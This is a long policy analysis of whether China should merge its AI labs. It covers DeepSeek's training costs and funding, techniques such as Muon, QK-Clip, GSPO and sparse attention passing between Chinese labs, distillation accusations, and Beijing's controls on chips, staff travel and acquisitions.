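That much work would take all 2,048 chips about 57 days. The total leaves out salaries and, as the report states, earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, say experts widely dispute the figure. It may well be right for the final run, which is all the report claims, but it is a poor guide to the cost of setting up a lab that can make such a model. If Patel's guess about DeepSeek's chips was right, the final run used only about 4 percent of them, and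 the rest were free for experiments and serving users.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's o1, and the published scores were close. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2 for o1, and 71.5 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 75.7 for o1. By May, an update had raised R1's score on the science questions to 81 percent and on the 2025 AIME from 70 to 87.5 percent, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

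### DeepSeek's position in late 2026

DeepSeek is no longer clearly China's best lab. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described the lab's August release as an attempt to regain ground against fast-moving domestic rivals. DeepSeek released its newest model, V4.1 Flash 1017, on 17 October. Ten days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 32 points on a new version of its index, which tied it with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for the highest score among models with downloadable weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

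The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, because Flash is its smaller and cheaper line. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, the model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. On one demanding coding test it scored 28 percent, higher than any other open-weight model, including Kimi, though Opus 5.5 scored 46. On scientific research tasks it scored 13 percent, compared with 34 for Kimi and 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

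DeepSeek can still improve a model substantially without a bigger training run. In July it redid only the post-training of the V4 Flash preview, keeping the same design and size. By DeepSeek's own account, the new version far outscored the preview of the larger V4 Pro on tests of agent work.

### Two meanings of talent independence

Commentators often describe DeepSeek's researchers as independent, which may mean either that they did not need foreign training or that they are free to choose what they work on. A merger would mainly threaten their freedom to choose their work, but the best data are about their training.

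Those data come from the Hoover Institution, where Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers up to April 2026. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share was slightly higher, at 111 of 201, in the first version of the study, a Stanford HAI policy brief from a year earlier.

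But of the 31 core researchers who appear on all seven papers, only ten have purely Chinese careers on record. The 80 authors who had ever been affiliated with an American institution were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. He may have been right, since an affiliation can come from a short visit or a joint project, but DeepSeek as a whole has benefited from American universities.

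The study shows that China can train frontier researchers at home. If anything, this slightly strengthens the case for a state merger, because a national lab that recruited mainly from Chinese universities would depend less on people who have lived abroad and might be less willing to work in secrecy. The study doesn't test whether those graduates would invent as much under a state plan. The best evidence on that question is Liang's account of how MLA began, which is detailed but is a single story from an interested party.

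### Why Liang wanted more chips and money

Liang's own statements also help the case for pooling. When the interviewers asked in 2024 whether DeepSeek would raise capital, he replied that money had never been its problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. Two years later chips were still short. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the bigger internet companies got. (The next stage of the story, DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei's chips, belongs with the government's pressure on AI labs.)

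Money has since become a problem too. When DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, Liang supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, which would keep him in charge (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. China's national AI fund also took part, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). This is somewhat inconsistent with Liang's statement to investors in May that the government "won't give me a single cent".

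DeepSeek raised a second round of funding in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), published on 20 November, puts the company's value at about 615.5 billion yuan. The new investors, including the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, reportedly paid about 105.5 billion yuan for the 17.3 percent they hold through a joint vehicle. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the round, which gives it about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek and little formal power.

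The two rounds total roughly $23 billion, more than 4,000 times V3's quoted training cost. A lab that could stay near the frontier for $6 million a model would not need to raise that much.

DeepSeek's work has also shifted towards post-training. That stage took only 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million chip-hours, but in the leaked transcript Liang says half of DeepSeek's core researchers now spend their time labelling data for it. He says expert data is too expensive for DeepSeek to buy on the American scale, but that the main limit on expanding this work is time, because American labs started earlier. A merger couldn't undo that head start, though it could stop five labs from labelling the same kinds of data separately.

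Liang agrees with one argument for consolidation. He told investors that China has far too many companies building foundation models, that they are all doing the same thing, and that this spreads resources thin. But he expects falling profits to drive out all but three or four serious competitors, with no need for a government order. If three or four labs remained, one could still pursue an idea that another had rejected.

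### Whether independence or compute explains the success

DeepSeek had both freedom and chips, so its success alone can't show what either would have achieved without the other. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had money and chips in 2024, but none of them came up with MLA first. Liang concluded that "more investments do not equal more innovation". Many independent Chinese start-ups had no such breakthrough either, and few of them had 10,000 A100s. GRPO suggests that freedom and chips mattered at different stages. A few students could develop it on a small model, but using it to produce R1 required a very large one.

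The freedom also depended on the chips. A lab can let people use its cluster without approval only if it has plenty of chips for each researcher. Merging labs wouldn't change that ratio by itself, because it would pool the researchers along with the chips. If five labs each have 100 researchers and 10,000 chips, the merged lab has 500 researchers and 50,000 chips, which is still 100 chips per researcher. Its researchers would have no more room to experiment than before, and less during a very large training run.

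Liang made the decision to stockpile chips independently. A state planner in 2021 would have been unlikely to give thousands of scarce processors to a stock trader who, according to his business partner, could not explain what he wanted them for. So DeepSeek is good evidence for concentrating compute, but not for letting officials decide where to concentrate it.

A supporter of merging could reply that the state should put Liang in charge, much as *AI 2027* gives the merged project to DeepCent. He has a strong record of choosing what to work on, and he would probably protect his researchers' free time better than an official would. But his choices would then bind everyone in the merged lab, and a researcher who disagreed would have to persuade him. In the leaked minutes, he calls world models, which learn to simulate physical surroundings, irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence. He thinks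 the central problem is getting models to learn continuously, and he admits that nobody has found a method that works.

He might also be the wrong choice by the time the merger was complete. In February 2025, an official picking one lab to lead the country would almost certainly have picked DeepSeek, but twenty months later Moonshot's best model was 14 points ahead of DeepSeek's newest on Artificial Analysis' index.

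## Rival Chinese labs that build on each other's work

Moonshot overtook DeepSeek partly by starting from DeepSeek's design. Chinese labs compete for customers, staff and chips, but most release their models and explain how they built them. A rival can adopt a method, fix its flaws and publish the fix, which the first lab can then adopt. The labs' technical reports show several methods moving between firms this way, and usually show how much each change helped.

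### Moonshot's changes to DeepSeek's design

In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report, describes a design close to that of DeepSeek-V3, with the same memory-saving form of attention (MLA). Moonshot mainly changed the proportions:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
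| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts | 256 | 384 |
| Experts used for each token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Both main changes came from experiments on small models. Moonshot found that using 8 of 384 experts took about 13 percent less compute than using 8 of 256 to reach the same quality. Halving the number of attention heads from 128 to 64 made the model very slightly worse, but with 128 heads, K2 would have needed 83 percent more compute to process a text of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot accepted the loss because it wanted K2 to work as an agent, which means reading a lot of long text.

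The bigger gain came from the optimiser, the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States introduced in 2024, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. It evens out the change so that a few strong patterns in the data don't drown out the weaker ones.

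Moonshot showed that the Muon optimiser worked on a 16-billion-parameter language model, as *Dion* (2025), a paper on a competing optimiser, acknowledges. Moonshot found Muon about twice as efficient as AdamW, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Another comparison, *Muon* (2025), found that it needed 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute. Adopting Muon may therefore help a lab about as much as merging with a lab with equal compute, which would double the compute available for a training run. However, the comparisons used fairly small models, and labs don't train trillion-parameter models twice to compare optimisers.

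Muon also caused a problem in larger models. Under Muon, some heads' attention scores (the products of queries and keys) kept growing. In a test model with 53 billion parameters they passed 1,000, which can wreck a training run. One common remedy is to rescale the keys, but MLA never builds the full keys when the model is in use. Moonshot therefore needed a remedy that suited DeepSeek's design, and came up with QK-Clip:

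1. After each training step, the software looks up the largest attention score in each head.
2. If the score is 100 or less, it leaves the head alone.
3. If the score is higher, it divides 100 by the score, takes the square root, and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by the result.

If the score is 400, the square root of 100/400 is one half, so the software halves both sets of weights. The score is a product of the two, so it falls to a quarter of its value, or 100. The part of the query and key that marks position needs slightly different treatment. With QK-Clip, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the model's error. This reliability was valuable because a lab with few chips can't spare the computing time for many failed runs.

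Z.ai solved a related problem differently. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on its February 2026 model, says that Muon and MLA worked poorly together in Z.ai's tests. A small model that combined them scored 33.5 on a coding test, compared with 38.5 for a model with a more conventional form of attention. Z.ai then applied Muon separately to each head's part of the matrix. The coding score rose to 36.7, and the attention scores stayed stable without clipping. Z.ai says this closed the gap, which is a fair description of the results on a reading test, but the coding score was still 1.8 points lower.

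DeepSeek adopted Muon too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites Moonshot's work on the optimiser and reports faster, more stable training, though DeepSeek left out QK-Clip. Moonshot and Z.ai had adopted MLA from DeepSeek, and within two years DeepSeek was using an optimiser that Moonshot had helped show was effective.

### Alibaba's correction to GRPO

Alibaba found a flaw in GRPO, DeepSeek's cheaper reinforcement learning method, which compares several answers to the same problem. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that very large models sometimes collapsed during GRPO training, and that going back to an earlier saved version and changing the settings often didn't help.

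They trace the trouble to a shortcut that labs take to use their chips efficiently. A lab has the model write a large batch of answers, then updates the model several times, using part of the batch each time. By the later updates, the answers come from an outdated version of the model. GRPO corrects for this one token at a time, weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. Each ratio rests on a single example, so it is noisy, and the noise builds up over a long answer.

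The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because an update can change which experts the model uses. In Alibaba's 48-layer test model, each update changed about 10 percent of the experts chosen for the same answer.

Alibaba's replacement, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose an answer has four tokens with ratios of 2, 0.5, 1 and 1. GRPO gives the first token four times as much weight as the second. GSPO takes the fourth root of the four ratios' product, which is 1, and weights every token equally. If an answer's overall ratio is too far from 1, GSPO can drop the whole answer from the update.

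Zheng and colleagues show the gain in training curves but give no overall number for it. With the same compute and problems, the model trained with GSPO did better on competition mathematics and two coding tests. GSPO also removed the need for a workaround that used extra memory to store the old model's choice of experts and replay it. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

Alibaba's explanation for the improvement may be partly wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a later experiment on one of Alibaba's open models, in which training went almost equally well with and without the answer-level weights. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from dropping whole answers. Other researchers could run this experiment because Alibaba had published both the method and a model to test it on.

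DeepSeek doesn't seem to have switched. Its V4 report, published nine months after Alibaba's paper, still names GRPO as the method it used. Separate labs can leave a disagreement like this unresolved and see whose models improve faster. Managers of a merged lab could do that too, but they would have to choose to fund both methods.

### How sparse attention spread

In September 2025 DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. A fast, low-compute step called the indexer first scores the earlier tokens. The model then applies full attention only to those with the highest scores, typically 2,048 of them, or 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token text.

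Z.ai tested several alternatives to DeepSeek's method before adopting it for GLM-5. One of Z.ai's small models scored 75 on a test of finding and using information in texts of 128,000 tokens. Letting half the layers see only nearby text cut the score to 45. Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary instead of a full record of the text, cut it to 64. Z.ai's improved versions of these two methods scored 70 and 67. DeepSeek's method lost only about a third of a point, although Z.ai tested it on a different model. The method also reduced the computation for attention on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

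Adopting DeepSeek's method also took little training. Z.ai needed 20 billion tokens for the main stage of adapting GLM-5, while DeepSeek had used 944 billion for its own model. Part of the difference may be that DeepSeek trained for longer than necessary, but Z.ai could find that out with so little training only because DeepSeek had already published a recipe that worked. Z.ai then refined the method in GLM-5.2 by running one indexer for every four layers, which saves most of the scoring work, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026).

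Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of the Gated DeltaNet approach that Z.ai had tested and rejected. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 overtook the month-old GLM-5.2 and came just behind the leading American models on many benchmarks. This shows that a strong model could use an approach that looked poor in a rival's tests, though it doesn't prove that Moonshot's attention was better, since K3 is nearly four times the size of GLM-5. Z.ai had added Gated DeltaNet to a small model that was already trained, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. A merged lab that relied on Z.ai's result might have dropped the approach.

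Moonshot later combined the two approaches by adding a version of DeepSeek's method to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Youlong Ding, 2026). That made six Chinese developers, including MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent, that had used some form of the method within 13 months.

### Why several attempts can beat one

Suppose five labs each try a different new method, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. So the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single attempt. If a successful lab publishes its method, the others can use it too.

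Splitting the compute among five labs would probably lower each lab's chance of success. But each lab's chance would have to fall below about 4.4 percent before the five together were less likely to produce at least one success than a single well-funded attempt with a 20 percent chance. At 5 percent each, the five would still have a 23 percent chance of at least one success.

This calculation works well for small experiments, because a few chips are often enough to tell whether an idea is promising. It may not work at all for a frontier training run, because if five labs each have too few chips for the run, none of them has any chance of success.

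The economist Richard Nelson argued in a 1961 paper, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*, that when nobody can tell in advance which design will work best, it can be cheaper to start several and choose between them after seeing early results. This works best when the early stages cost little compared with the final one and the sponsor learns a lot from them. Most AI research meets both conditions, since the small tests come before the expensive run.

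Nelson's argument is about a single sponsor deciding how many attempts to pay for, so it supports parallel research but not necessarily separate companies. A merged Chinese lab could start five projects, compare the early results, and use all its chips on the best one. Z.ai did something similar on a small scale when it compared several kinds of attention. The merged lab would have an advantage over separate companies because its managers would see the failures that those companies keep to themselves.

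In a merged lab, one leadership would set the tests and interpret the results. Z.ai and Moonshot reached different conclusions about running summaries because they had different models, aims and researchers. If the same managers judged every project, they would tend to cancel the same kinds of ideas, so five projects could amount to fewer than five independent attempts.

### How copying reduces the number of independent attempts

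Separate companies can also make the same bet. The 67 percent figure assumes that the labs succeed or fail independently. If all five copy the same design, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success falls back to 20 percent. If there is an even chance that they all copy one design or all pursue independent ones, the chance of success is about 44 percent, halfway between the two.

Open publication makes this kind of copying easier. Copying clearly helps when a lab adopts something that already works, but it is risky when every lab adopts a design before anyone knows its limits. Sparse attention may be an example of this risk. Ding argues that its rapid adoption could help explain why open-weight models have fallen further behind the best closed ones since mid-2026.

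The argument rests on a mathematical proof about one task. A model must combine information scattered across a text to work out which entry in a long table it needs, then look up that entry. Ordinary attention can do this perfectly in two layers. Ding proves that sparse attention can barely do better than guessing if it has too few layers for the number of tokens it selects.

The proof does not come close to explaining the gap, though. Ding also shows that sparse attention can solve the task with enough layers. If each layer selects 2,048 tokens, three layers are enough for a table of about four million entries (2,048 × 2,048). Leading Chinese models have dozens of layers. Training might still fail to find the solution, so real models could have a weakness here. But the timing is weak evidence, because the American labs' advantage in compute could also explain why the gap grew.

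The Chinese labs also still differ from one another. Their versions of sparse attention group and score tokens differently, and Moonshot uses its version alongside its own method. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found different priorities at the six companies it covered. DeepSeek and Moonshot were hiring mostly to improve language models and products built on them. Alibaba and ByteDance were also recruiting for robotics and wearable devices, and Z.ai had a separate unit for exploring new kinds of model.

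In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan. He argues that China would therefore stay near the frontier even if one or two companies stumbled badly. That seems right for mistakes that one company makes alone, but dozens of companies offer less protection if they all rely on the same flawed method.

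### What rivalry costs

The most obvious waste is repeated work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read what other labs have published. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those experiments another lab has already done. If, hypothetically, experiments took two-thirds of a lab's compute and a quarter of that went to repeats, ending the repetition would free a sixth of the lab's compute. That would be a worthwhile saving, but much smaller than the saving from Muon.

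Some repetition is also useful, because a method that works for its inventor may fail in another model. Z.ai found such a problem when it combined MLA with Muon, and the discovery led to an improvement.

Dividing compute among separate labs may be a bigger problem. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so merging those two would still leave them far behind. A merger that included Alibaba and ByteDance would make a much bigger difference if they gave up chips they now use for their own products.

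Price wars cost the labs revenue that they could have spent on research. Chinese journalists who interviewed DeepSeek's founder in 2024 credited its cheap V2 model with starting a price war that ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba soon joined. But low prices also give labs a strong reason to make their models cheaper to run. Ding notes that DeepSeek's sparse attention reportedly cut the cost of training and serving models on long texts by more than half. A merged lab with no domestic rival would earn more from each customer but would be under less pressure to find such savings.

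Labs also compete for the same researchers. When one Chinese lab hires another's staff, the country gains no new researchers and the first lab may lose months of work, but the move can spread knowledge that never appears in a technical report. Besides poaching, Chinese labs hire people early in their careers. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs ask for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs, and that nearly a fifth of the open engineering jobs in their Chinese data were for students and new graduates.

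After a merger, Chinese labs would no longer compete with each other for researchers, but foreign labs could still recruit them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. If the merged lab used its position as the only domestic employer to hold down pay, more researchers might leave for the United States.

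Publishing also has a drawback for China, because foreigners can read the same reports. Nvidia has built MuonClip, Moonshot's combination of Muon and QK-Clip, into its standard training software, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). South Korea's state-backed A.X K2 model has 64 attention heads partly because of Moonshot's findings, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). American labs can use Chinese methods too, and Epoch AI points out that if both sides become equally more efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

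This gives supporters of a merger one of their better arguments. A single lab could share every method among its own teams and keep the details from American labs, whereas methods spread between separate labs only when the labs publish or lose staff to one another. How much China would gain depends on whether American labs need the Chinese methods, and they may already have private equivalents of many. With secrecy, China would also lose some outside help, because other researchers test and improve open methods for free, as they did with GSPO.

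### Whether Chinese progress rests on distillation

Another explanation for the labs' progress depends much less on their rivalry. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs of secretly using Claude to train their own models. It counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic concludes that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

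OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Just Security argues that Chinese efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

Anthropic's account is specific. It says it traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its records. This calls for caution mainly about its conclusion, because a company can count suspicious exchanges on its own service much more easily than it can measure how much they improved someone else's model.

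Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next major model. He estimates that the other two labs may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, an open American model he worked on used about 20 billion tokens for one stage of post-training. Even so, he doubts distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training.

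Epoch AI gives more weight to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It estimates, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The benefit also depends on the size of the model being trained. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, not far below R1, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese, and R1 was free to download.

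Distillation could have mattered more than any single method described above if a several-fold saving applied to whole models. This is less likely because a model learns to reason and act largely through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is most useful for giving a model its first examples in a new area, and matters less as labs do more reinforcement learning afterwards. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) likewise calls distillation helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

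Distillation also can't explain the labs' methods. Claude's answers don't show which optimiser Anthropic used or how the model's attention works, so Moonshot could not have learned QK-Clip from them. The labs published these methods with experiments, and other researchers have tested several of the methods. Distillation better explains how well some models write code or use tools, the abilities Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax were trying to copy.

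The leading Chinese labs also don't all look equally dependent on distillation. Anthropic doesn't accuse Z.ai, Alibaba or ByteDance in its post. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, which checks whether models misidentify themselves as other models and how similar their answers are, found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models. The exceptions were Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Similar answers can have other causes, such as shared training text, so these results are only a rough guide.

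The dispute over distillation matters for the merger because a state lab could distil American models too. If distillation were the main source of Chinese progress, ending domestic rivalry would do less harm, and a single lab would avoid collecting the same data several times. The evidence suggests that distillation speeds up part of the work and the labs do the rest themselves. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because big technology companies have large stores of data from their own products. If American companies managed to block distillation, China might therefore end up with fewer independent labs, even without an order from Beijing.

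## Official pressure on AI labs over chips, staff and ownership

China's rival labs choose their own research methods, but they have less say over chips, travel and ownership. Since early 2025, officials have pressed them to use Chinese processors and held back American ones the labs wanted to buy. Officials have also told some researchers not to travel to the United States and reversed the sale of a start-up to Meta. A merged lab would answer to the same government and find it harder to refuse, so the harm from these interventions is some guide to the harm a merger would do.

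### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

The most often cited case is DeepSeek's. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), a Financial Times report from August 2025, says that the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after it released R1 that January. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips and met persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Huawei's for inference (running a finished model).

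Training demands more of chips than inference does. In a big training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so one faulty or slow chip can hold up all the others. A much smaller group of chips can answer a user's question, and if that group fails, the software can try again. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese chips had stability problems, slower connections between chips and worse software, all of which matter most in training.

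This account relies on unnamed sources. Three people said that the training had gone badly and that officials had encouraged the switch, though "encouraged" could mean anything from a friendly suggestion to what was effectively an order. Two described the visit by Huawei's engineers. Only one said the chips were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May, and another said that labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected. DeepSeek and Huawei did not comment.

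Other reports give different explanations for the delay. In June, TechNode (2025), citing The Information, blamed American restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip and said DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance. The Chinese news site 36Kr later reported a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, according to a translation in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. An insider told 36Kr that DeepSeek was adapting to new chips at the time and that its staff disagreed about the direction of training. A training run therefore probably failed, but it is much less clear how much of the delay Huawei's chips caused.

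The public record shows that DeepSeek did a lot of work for Chinese hardware. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it said the model's number format was meant for Chinese chips that would come out soon, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek previewed its next major model, V4, in April 2026. In V4's technical report, it describes a method for dividing work among chips, which it had checked on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026).

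Huawei said DeepSeek had used its chips for part of the training of V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) reported that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

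A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster also said that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Ascend chips instead of releasing new versions quickly (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026)). The account meant this as praise, so it had little reason to invent the delay, but it did have a reason to explain the delay as patriotic.

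ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek, more than any other lab, had to prove that Chinese chips could work, while its rivals used smuggled Nvidia chips or rented them abroad. It says DeepSeek lost money and staff as a result, and that the pressure probably led to the failed run that delayed V4 by months. Liang was probably responsible for some of the damage, because he spent the year after R1 on research without building much of a business and turned down a large company that wanted a 20 percent stake. Still, a delay of a few months is significant for DeepSeek, whose own technical report put V4 only three to six months behind the frontier.

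### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Officials have also limited what the labs can buy. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that America did not sell China even its third-best chips. Beijing responded by moving to restrict purchases of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). By mid-August officials were asking companies to justify their orders for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that officials had also warned AI firms to avoid the H20 over security and quality concerns. Olcott and Wu say the aim was to get companies to promote alternatives from Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon.

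The dispute then moved to the H200, a much stronger chip. In late 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the administration had reportedly approved ten. Beijing was now the main obstacle to sales. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers for training but should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. The total might be under 200,000 chips. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put that at less than half of what the companies had requested. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to relieve the shortage of training chips temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency.

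ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), China was granting import licences case by case, and each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

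An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the chips in Hong Kong amounted to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost a third of what the state data centre in *AI 2027* has in February 2027. The Chinese government kept the Hong Kong chips in storage while the country's best labs complained of a shortage, rather than gathering them for a merged lab as it does in the scenario.

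The limits also made chips more expensive. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allowed, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. Companies of that size can pay for substitutes or use data centres abroad. Smaller labs, which have produced many of China's best methods, have fewer ways around the limits.

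On 17 November 2026, a day after new American export rules came out, Nvidia said it would stop selling H200 chips to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the third quarter but now left them out of its forecasts (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

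Beijing can fairly say that this proves its point, because the American supply was unreliable. But chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working after sales stop, so if Beijing expected Washington to block sales again, it had a strong reason to let in as many chips as possible first.

### Staff travel, the sale of Manus and content review

In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

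The travel limits are mainly meant to protect secrets, and they could either speed up or slow down progress. Researchers who can't travel miss conversations at conferences, and Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to come home if they might not be able to leave again. But the limits also make it harder for American labs, which pay much more, to hire China's best people. The short-term effect is probably small, because much of what the labs share is in published reports. It would be larger in a merged lab that also stopped publishing.

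The government acted more openly over Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Its founders are Chinese, but they had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the purchase in January 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

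The aim of undoing the deal was to keep the technology and the people who made it under Chinese control. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so the reversal did little direct harm to China's frontier research, and it stopped Meta from getting the team. The larger harm may come later. Investors will pay less for a start-up if they think Beijing could block a foreign buyer, and ambitious founders may decide to leave China before they have anything worth selling. Manus itself still raised $500 million after the split.

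Content review has caused at least one clear delay. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, when the first companies received official approval. This held up the product more than the research, although Baidu lost several months of learning from a wider group of users. Review seems to be a much smaller obstacle now, since DeepSeek alone released new models or versions in April, July, August and October 2026.

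### Whether LongCat 2.0 justifies the pressure

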